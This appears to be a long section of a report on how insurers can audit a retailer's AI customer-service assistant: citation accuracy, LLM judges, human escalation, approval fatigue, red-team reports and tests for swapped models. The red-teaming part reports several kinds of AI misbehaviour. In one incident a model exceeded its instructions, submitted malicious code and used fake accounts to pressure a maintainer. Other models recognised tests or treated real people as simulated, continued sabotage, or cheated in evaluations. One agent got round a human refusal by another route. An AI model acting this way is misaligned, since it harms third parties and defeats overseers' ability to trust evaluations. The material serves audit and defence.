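The reported failure rate for systems that search the web depends heavily on what the researchers counted. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counted web addresses that never existed. Walters and colleagues counted citations that contradicted the answer. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that distorted their source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) counted any cited fact they could not confirm on the page.

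| What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The cited address never existed | 4.8% for models with web search, 10.7% for research agents | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* |
| The cited page contradicts the answer | 1.0% to 9.4%, depending on the model | Walters and colleagues |
| The sentence distorts the cited page | 12.3% to 44.9% | Seo and colleagues |
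| The cited page does not confirm the fact | 23% to 61% for leading models | Onweller and colleagues |

The highest rates deserve some caution. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as applying to all the uncited sentences before it, which probably added failures that a human reader would have excused. Like Seo and colleagues, they also relied on LLM judges, after checking samples of the judgments against human labels. In the study by Walters and colleagues, a person assigned or confirmed the label for every citation counted as unfaithful.

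Whether an error rate is measured per claim or per answer matters as much as how an error is defined. For a system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search of the EU's privacy law, Das and colleagues found errors in 1.5 percent of claims but in 20.1 percent of answers, because the average answer contained about 18 claims. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower figure. An insurer should ask for the rate per answer, since one false claim is enough for a lawsuit.

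An assistant that searches more may cite its sources less accurately. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited facts that the pages confirmed fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A retailer that lets its assistant search more widely should therefore repeat the test.

None of these rates applies directly to the retailer's assistant, which searches a small set of documents that the retailer chose. It may well do better than a system that searches the whole web, but the underwriter can find out only by testing it.

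### Replacing human checkers with an LLM

Human checking takes 33 hours for 200 answers, so an outsider will be tempted to use an LLM instead. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label, out of three, for 56 percent of the pairs. GPT-4o found no support in 18 percent of the pairs, while the judges found none in 35 percent.

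The human judges were sometimes wrong. When another person re-examined 537 pairs, the new labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.27) than with the first judges' (0.07). Both figures are low, so a single human checker is not a reliable standard either. But GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems similarly, which suggests that an LLM can help a retailer choose between two suppliers even if it gets the error rate wrong.

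LLM judges do better on narrower tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a judge on 70 pairs of medical claims and exact quotations from their sources. The judge agreed with one human annotator on 91 percent of the pairs and with the other on 89 percent, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91 percent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated method on a harder task, finding the support for a sentence among all the material an AI agent had received. The method matched the human verdict 76 percent of the time.

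The result can depend heavily on which checker is used. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automated checkers on the same answers and got unsupported rates from about 3 to 18 percent. A retailer free to choose its checker could pick the one that gave the rate it preferred.

Error rates measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. On a public set of scientific claims, the strictest of the five checkers that Goo and colleagues used wrongly rejected 75 percent of the supported claims. Yet none of the five rejected more than about 18 percent of the citations in the AI systems' answers. The outsider therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the retailer's own answers before correcting the judge's totals.

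Automated checks can also skip claims. Many systems split an answer into separate claims and then check each one. *GANDR* notes that its human validation could not detect claims that the splitting step had dropped. If the software drops the sentence about the heating element, the kettle answer will look better grounded than it is.

For an audit, people should label the 200 answers without seeing an LLM's verdicts. In the TREC study, agreement with GPT-4o rose to 72 percent among judges who saw its labels, perhaps partly because the labels influenced them. Once the outsider has used the people's labels to measure the LLM's errors, the LLM can screen the rest of the year's traffic and send doubtful answers to a person. This screening would be most useful in the days after the retailer changes a policy, when the index is most likely to be out of date, as long as the LLM compares the answers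 with the new policy rather than the passages the assistant retrieved.

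## Checking human escalation

An LLM that screens the retailer's answers is useful only if somebody deals with the ones it flags. The same is true of a filter that refers doubtful replies to staff, and of the $200 refund limit. Deployers often say all of these have "a human in the loop". An outsider can confirm in an afternoon that cases reach a person, but needs weeks to find out whether that person decides them well.

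### Approval, handover and later review

"Human escalation" can refer to three arrangements. In approval, the assistant proposes an action, such as a refund above $200, and a person must agree before it happens. In a handover, the assistant passes the conversation to a person, who finishes it. In later review, staff read a sample of finished conversations.

Approval and handover can stop a mistake before it affects the customer. Later review happens too late for that, but it may uncover a repeated fault and let the retailer reverse a refund. The difference can matter legally in Britain, where people have a right to ask for a human review of significant decisions that a computer made alone, such as the refusal of a loan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, writes in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that spot checks do not satisfy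 this right, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

A retailer could write "human oversight" on an insurer's form whether its staff read 50 conversations a week or approve every refund. The underwriter should ask which actions staff must approve and which they check only by reading conversations.

### What sends a case to a person

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
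|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | "Let me speak to someone" | The assistant keeps offering its own help |
| Topic | An injury or a threat to sue | The customer uses words the software does not look for |
| Low confidence | The search finds no relevant passage | The model is wrong but scores as confident |
| Money at stake | A refund above $200 | The customer splits the refund into two |

Some systems also escalate after repeated problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automated check that blocks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

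An insurer should rely least on low confidence as a trigger for human escalation, because a false warranty answer is most dangerous when nothing about it looks doubtful. A money limit is the easiest trigger to verify, provided it is built into the payment software.

### Posing as a customer

To test the escalation route, the outsider writes to the assistant as a customer and sets off each trigger. They ask for a person in one message, mention a burn from a heater in another, and request a $250 refund in a third. They note whether a person takes over, how long it takes, and whether the customer has to explain everything again. Repeating the test at night and in Spanish is often more useful than adding new messages, since staff may work only during office hours and in one language.

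This test takes a few hours and requires only a customer account and permission. But it measures how quickly a supervisor responds, not how carefully they review the request, so one who approves every refund within ten seconds would pass.

### The staffing calculation

An underwriter can also check some claims about human review with arithmetic. Suppose the retailer says its assistant passes 3 percent of conversations to a person, who reviews each one properly. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is 300 reviews, or 40 hours of work if each takes 8 minutes. A reviewer with 6.5 productive hours in a shift can do about 49 reviews, so the retailer needs just over six reviewers on duty every day. To cover seven days with people who work five, it would have to employ nearly nine, before allowing for holidays and illness.

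A retailer with two reviewers cannot be doing what it claims. The reviewers have 13 hours a day between them, enough for 97 cases at 8 minutes each. At that pace, the backlog passes 1,000 cases within five days. To clear the queue every evening, they would have to spend an average of 2.6 minutes on each case.

The result depends on each review taking 8 minutes. A retailer might reply that its reviews take only 3 minutes, which would add up to 15 hours a day, almost few enough for two reviewers. The outsider can then ask to watch a few reviews, since reading the conversation, opening the order history and checking the returns policy may well take longer than 3 minutes.

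The underwriter needs only the number of escalated cases, the time per case and the number of reviewers on each shift. An auditor can confirm all three from the log and the staff rota.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may agree too readily with the assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and similar work, it leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. Medical studies have found it too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

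Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested people on a task similar to a refund supervisor's. They asked 2,784 participants to check figures taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and put errors in some of them. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

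If the retailer's supervisors are similar, they will usually notice a $350 refund on a $35 kettle, but they will more often miss that the warranty excludes kettles used in an office.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. People with a less favourable view of AI did better because they let fewer errors through. Participants who had to type in a correction for every figure they rejected made fewer rejections, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. A retailer should therefore expect more approvals if supervisors can approve a refund with a click but must write a paragraph to refuse one.

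### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. The best recent data come from programming agents, which ask the user before running a command. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

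A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To find out, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

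Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review after the check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify replacing human approval with its own check. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. People did much better in a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those who had to approve each action approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, so they stopped about 60 percent. Because the two results, 14 and 60 percent, are so far apart, an underwriter can't assume any particular figure for the retailer's supervisors.

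People who tire of approval requests also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had chosen a setting that allows everything. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of the 16 users it studied had clicked "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

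An auditor should look at the supervisor's screen to confirm that it shows the customer's order and the relevant policy beside the proposed refund. The auditor should also ask whether supervisors can approve refunds in bulk or turn on automatic approval, and check the settings history to see whether anyone has.

### Green's critique and the case for human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials must be free to overrule it, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they overrule one, they often make the outcome worse.

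Green also objects that these policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a poor system, point to the official who signs off its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. An insurer could reasonably ask a deployer for the same evidence.

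The critique applies less strongly to some of the retailer's decisions. Many government algorithms predict something that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a supervisor who doubts a refund can get information the assistant may not have, by looking up the order, asking for a photograph of the kettle or telephoning the customer.

People also examine requests more closely when they have something substantial to judge. The Claude Code users who approved 97 percent of individual commands rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. In the experiment on overreaching agents, having people approve each action stopped 25 percentage points more overreach than having them write rules in advance, in the initial sample of 94 participants. An early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that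 employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Evidence from medicine gives only limited support for human escalation as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians who use an LLM do better on average than clinicians without one, but do not reliably do better than the LLM alone. The second comparison matters more here because the person is supposed to catch the LLM's mistakes.

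On this evidence, human review is most likely to help when there are few cases, the stakes are high and the reviewer has information that the system lacks. It is sensible to have supervisors approve the 50 or so refund requests above $200 each day, but they would probably review those less well if they had to approve every smaller refund too.

### What review records show

The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, calls for a log of every decision a reviewer overrules, with the reasons. It also calls for a manageable caseload and for reviewers with the authority and independence to challenge the system. An auditor can check most of this from records and interviews.

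Time per review can reveal impossibly fast work, such as 60 approvals in five minutes, but it is a poor measure of quality. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy, and the average time per figure was the same for right and wrong judgements. But a statistical model that adjusted for attitudes, age and other differences linked more time to higher accuracy. A retailer could also meet a minimum review time by having the software keep each case open for a few minutes.

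The auditor should ask how many cases are waiting for human review at the end of each day and how long the oldest has waited. A queue that suddenly empties every Friday afternoon suggests that somebody is approving cases in bulk.

To check authority, the auditor can trace a sample of refusals to the payment processor and confirm that no money moved. With AI agents, the auditor also has to check that the agent did not get around the refusal, for example by giving a customer $250 in store credit after a supervisor refused a $250 refund. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. Interviews can show whether managers discourage refusals, for instance by ranking supervisors on how many cases they close.

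The overrule rate is the figure that deployers most like to quote, and it is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds and supervisors refuse 2 percent. There may have been 20 bad proposals, all of which the supervisors caught. Or there may have been 200, of which they caught a tenth and paid out on the other 180. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of good ones that they wrongly refuse, then

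overrule rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*.

The retailer's records give only the left side. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A high rate doesn't prove quality either, because it may mean that the assistant is bad or that the supervisors refuse good claims. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring *c* and *w* on cases whose right answer is already known.

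### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have measured *c* for years. Their X-ray machines add an image of a gun, knife or bomb to some scans of passengers' bags, typically between 1 and 4 percent of them. This method is called threat image projection. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and learn immediately whether it was an inserted image. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must take extra training.

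*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones, so the method measures something useful. But the scores overstated performance. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones, perhaps because some projected images look artificial.

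The study also shows how many planted cases an employer needs to compare individuals. Reliability here means the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill, not luck. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

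Increasing the number of images from 93 to 159 gives a *k* of 1.71 and raises the reliability from *r* = 0.7 to 0.8, the minimum usually recommended when a score has consequences for an employee. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. Screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images, and their scores had clustered near the top. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

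Tiredness also affects airport screeners. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

### Planting errors for the retailer's reviewers

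The ICO suggests a similar test for AI decisions, called mystery shopping, which uses deliberately misleading information to check whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. At the retailer, the outsider could prepare cases in which the assistant recommends a refund because a kettle is five weeks old, while the order record gives its age as 14 months. One senior employee would add the cases to the supervisors' queue and make sure the payment software does not pay the refunds. The outsider should include errors that supervisors can spot only if they know the policy, since Beck and colleagues found these the hardest to catch. The set should also include correct recommendations, to measure how often supervisors wrongly refuse them.

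If the retailer planted errors in 3 percent of its 300 daily cases, reviewers would get nine such cases a day and spend a little over an hour on them in total. An insurer assessing the whole team would have 100 results in about 11 days. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 errors, the 95 percent interval for their catch rate would run from about 71 to 87 percent. Comparing six individual reviewers on 100 planted errors each would take about 67 working days. The outsider can also compare results from the start and end of shifts.

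The airport results suggest treating the measured rate as optimistic. Planting errors also changes the behaviour being measured, because people are better at finding things that turn up regularly. This benefits the retailer while the planting continues, but if the planting stops in April, a rate measured in March may not hold in June.

### Conversations the assistant kept

None of these checks covers a customer who should have reached a person but never did. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports a similar gap in automated recruitment. Most employers believed that their hiring managers were making the decisions, but managers facing large numbers of applications were often unlikely to look at candidates whom the software had scored low. As a result, the software alone decided many of those applications.

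The retailer's assistant handles 9,700 of its 10,000 daily conversations without escalating them to a person. The outsider should draw a random sample of these and have people judge whether each one should have been escalated under the retailer's own rules. Reviewing 300 conversations at five minutes each takes 25 hours. If two of them should have been escalated, the best estimate is about 65 missed cases a day, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 18 to 230. The interval is wide, but 65 missed cases a day is a large number compared with the 300 a day that do reach a person.

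Searching the saved conversations for words such as "burned", "lawyer" or "manager" will find missed escalations faster. This can prove that escalation sometimes fails, but it doesn't measure how often.

This sample also guards against an easy way to make the staffing figures add up. A retailer with two reviewers could change its triggers so that the assistant passes on 1 percent of conversations instead of 3, which would clear the backlog and give each case its 8 minutes. The log would show that 200 fewer customers a day were reaching a person, and the sample would help show how many of them had needed to.

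## Checking red-team reports and whether they still apply

In red-teaming, testers search for failures that nobody has listed yet, whereas planted cases measure how a safeguard handles errors the outsider has already thought of. At the retailer, testers might try to talk the assistant into giving a refund above $200 or revealing another customer's address.

Red-teaming has a start and an end, while the other safeguards should be active all year. An outsider can confirm that it took place and what it covered, but this doesn't show that the assistant is safe now. The testers may have missed a failure, and the retailer may have changed the assistant after they left.

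### Confirming that the test took place

The outsider should get the report directly from the testing firm, since the retailer could edit a copy. The outsider should then choose 20 attempts from the testers' notes and look for them in the retailer's logs, which takes an afternoon. If all 20 are there, with the model version and system prompt that customers were using that week, the testers very probably attacked the live assistant. If none are there, they may have worked on a separate copy of the assistant.

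A confirmed red-team test is evidence only that the safeguard is present. The safeguard is in operation if the retailer tests again whenever the assistant changes in an important way, and its effect depends on whether the retailer fixes the failures found. A retailer that receives a list of nine failures and fixes none is no safer than before. It may be worse off in court, where a customer's lawyer could use the list to show that the retailer knew about the failures.

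### What a usable report contains

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report give its scope, anything the auditors left out and why, the level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. A red-team report needs more detail about the testing. A usable report for the retailer might contain the following.

| Item | In the retailer's report |
|---|---|
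| System and version | The live assistant from June 8 to 19, with its model version, system prompt and filter settings |
| Tools enabled | Order lookup and refunds, both connected to the real payment system |
| Independence | An outside firm on a fixed fee, with no other work for the retailer |
| Hours | Two testers, 80 hours in total |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts and a copy of the system prompt |
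| Attempts | 640, of which 300 concerned refunds, 200 private data and 140 product safety |
| Failures | Nine, each with a transcript and a rating of how serious it is |
| Fixes and retests | The retailer fixed seven, and six of those passed a retest |
| Exclusions | Spanish conversations and the mobile app, for lack of time |

To interpret the result, the underwriter needs to know what the testers had access to. Finding nothing in 80 hours is better evidence that the safeguards work if the testers had read the system prompt, because they knew which rules to attack and didn't have to guess.

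The number of attempts is easy to inflate. Software can send 640 variations of one request in a few minutes, and the last 639 may add very little. If AI agents made the attempts, the report should also give the limit on their computing power. AISI showed in 2026 that raising this limit changes how capable agents appear in tests, so agents with a low limit may miss failures that they would find with a higher one. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. An AI tester that cheats could report a failure it never produced, so the outsider should read some of the transcripts.

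Retests have to allow for chance, because an attack that worked on an LLM yesterday may fail today. If an attack still works one time in five after a supposed fix, a single retest has an 80 percent chance of missing it. Fourteen retests reduce that chance to about 4 percent. The testers should also vary the wording, because otherwise the retailer could pass by blocking the exact sentences in the report.

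Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and from being paid according to the result. They add that an auditor who hopes for repeat work may still feel pressure to please the company. In other fields, independence typically comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A single client could easily provide more than that for a small red-teaming firm, so the underwriter should ask what share of the firm's fees comes from the company it tested. For a large policy, the insurer could choose and pay the testers itself.

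### How an accurate report can mislead

If the testers spent all 80 hours trying and failing to make the assistant write insults, their report would truthfully find no problems. But the insurer's losses would come from refunds and false safety advice, which nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". The underwriter can guard against this by comparing the scope of the tests with the losses the policy covers.

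*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in developers' own plans. It scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, and most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks. The scores cover only written commitments, so some developers may do more open-ended testing than their policies promise.

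The tested system may also differ from the one customers use. If the retailer disconnected the refund tool for the test, no tester could have obtained a refund, however weak the assistant was. The retailer could also have used a stricter filter during the two-week test.

Sometimes the difference between the tested and deployed setups makes a system look worse. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models were off. AISI said the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested. The incident is serious evidence about the model,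 but an underwriter can't infer from it how often a shop's assistant, with its filters on and few tools beyond refunds, would do anything comparable.

Withheld findings are harder to detect. Suppose a poor assistant has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test with no serious finding. A retailer that commissions three tests and shows only the best has a 66 percent chance of having a clean report. The underwriter should ask for a list of every test in the past two years, including any that the retailer stopped early.

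A retailer can also press the testers to soften a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors before publication but would keep a record of its objections. If the company publishes only a summary, they want the auditor to attest that the summary is fair. They recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. An underwriter can do the same when a report is missing.

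### Why a clean result gives no failure rate

If 300 randomly chosen conversations are all clean, the sampling formula gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate for ordinary traffic. Three hundred failed attacks don't give such a bound, because the testers did not draw them at random from a known population, and each attempt probably depended on what they had learned from the previous one.

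Attackers search for the weakest point and use it repeatedly, rather than choosing at random. Suppose one customer message in 100,000 uses a wording that makes the assistant pay $190 without checking the order. A random sample of 300 messages would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it, and in ordinary traffic it would come up about once every ten days. But a fraudster who discovered the wording could send it 100 times in a night and collect $19,000.

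AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so when a red team finds nothing, the safest assumption is that it stopped too early. The underwriter should ask how hard the remaining failures are to find.

### Measuring effort instead

The most useful figure is how much skilled work the testers needed to find the first serious failure. The 40-fold rise in expert time that AISI reported is this kind of measure.

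The underwriter can compare the effort an attack takes with what the attacker would gain. If it takes 40 hours to find a way to get false refunds, and the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour, the attack costs $2,000. It is profitable if it yields $19,000. But if the retailer has an alarm that stops refunds after the tenth one, the attacker gets only $1,900 and loses money, even though the assistant is no harder to fool.

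A test that finds no failures also gives some information about how much effort it takes to find one. If testers find failures at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). As with the sampling formula, the 95 percent upper bound on *λ* is then about 3/*T*.

After 80 hours of testing without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one failure every 27 hours. This bound applies only to people with the same skill, tools and access as the testers. It also assumes a constant failure rate, which is a simplification because testers usually try their best ideas first.

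The hours of human work needed to break a safeguard may overstate its protection, because attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that gets past the best-defended systems.

A second team can help estimate how much the first team missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit, as a way to check its quality. For red-teaming, the two lists of failures can also go into a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

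estimated total = (failures found by team A × failures found by team B) / failures found by both.

If team A finds 12 failures, team B finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 of them, so about four remain undiscovered. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to 60, with 40 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

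At an assumed $200 an hour, each 80-hour test costs $16,000. A second team therefore makes sense only for a large policy.

### Models that recognise a test

An LLM that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures.

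In the July 2026 incident, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. AISI (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Anthropic likewise found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

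Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement. An underwriter who has only a retailer's report cannot settle that question for the retailer's model.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So a retailer should not dismiss a failure just because the assistant "knew it was a test". Readers should be more cautious about a clean result. AISI found no research sabotage by three earlier Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos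 Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI still urged caution, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. The retailer's testers have an easier job because they can use the live assistant through customer accounts with real orders. Their attempts may still look suspicious to the model, but a real fraudster's attempts would look suspicious too.

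### What can change after the test

Even a thorough test applies only to the system the testers attacked. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change.

When the assistant gets a new tool, the old findings remain true but don't cover that tool. If the retailer lets the assistant issue store credit in August, the June report contains no evidence about store credit. An edit to the system prompt can also undo a repair, for example when an employee shortens the prompt and deletes the sentence that the retailer added after the test to fix a problem.

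The retailer's documents change all the time, and most updates, such as a new price for a kettle, hardly affect security. But adding customer reviews to the document store deserves a new test, because anyone who can post a review can then put text in front of the model.

The retailer can prove that these parts have not changed. On the last day of the test, it gives the insurer a hash of the system prompt, tool list, filter settings and list of document sources. An auditor can later check this hash against the live settings. Harmless edits change the hash too, so the retailer should also keep a dated history of its edits.

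This doesn't work for a rented model, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider may replace it with a new version under the same name, or with a cheaper one. The auditor then has to check the model's answers for signs of a change.

### Statistical tests for a swapped model

An LLM can give a different answer each time, so one changed answer proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once. The auditor sends the same set of questions repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same question, the auditor counts how many positions contain the same character. Let *S* be the average share of matching positions. The distance between the two sources is

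*D* = *S*(copy, copy) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(copy, service).

If the copy and the service run the same model, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the copy match in 30 percent of positions on average, two from the service match in 34 percent, and one from each match in 27 percent. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27, or 0.10.

To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.10, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. If that happens less than 5 percent of the time, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

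The test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money) when it used 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time, but detected swaps between two versions of Meta's Llama only about three quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. Some differed more from the published model than a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. The researchers disclosed this tie and shared no results with providers before publication. An underwriter should expect a red team to disclose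 such ties too.

A flagged service may still be honest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to various services and to their own copies of the same models, with random variation switched off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

A dishonest provider can also escape detection. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that used a quantized model for only a fifth of its answers, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model's style, but these could not tell quantized models from the originals. Asking the model for its name did not help either, because it could usually give only its model family, and a system prompt could make it give a false name.

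The probabilities a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence, but many services don't disclose them, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust method, if the provider offers it.

A newer test is cheaper and more sensitive. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the auditor can compare those rates with the genuine model's. They tested 16 current models with five such questions and 50 answers to each. For the four models they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to record the genuine model's choices.

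Minor changes in settings, such as a short neutral system prompt or a different limit on answer length, also often made the same model fail the test, so it can't distinguish a swapped model from an edited prompt. Miao and colleagues also leave open what to do about a provider that recognises the questions and sends only those to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which found unofficial resellers making false claims about models, warns that passing the test by Gao and colleagues does not guarantee honest service.

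These tests need a trusted source for comparison. If the retailer rents its model from a reseller, the auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. If the retailer rents directly from the developer of a closed model, no independent copy exists, but the auditor can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues also suggest this use.

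The same idea could work for the whole assistant. During red-teaming, the auditor would record ten answers to each of 25 ordinary customer questions, then repeat this later. The test would react to edited prompts as well as new models, and either is a reason to look at the red-team report again. The questions should concern policies that rarely change, so that new prices don't trigger an alarm. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues tested a complete support assistant, so the auditor would first have to measure how often the test raises a false alarm. If it works as intended, a weekly test at the 5 percent level would raise two or three false alarms a year, and one at the 1 percent level about one every two years.

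A real alarm doesn't prove that the assistant has become more dangerous, and the new model may even be safer. On one set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance *D* and the difference in accuracy.

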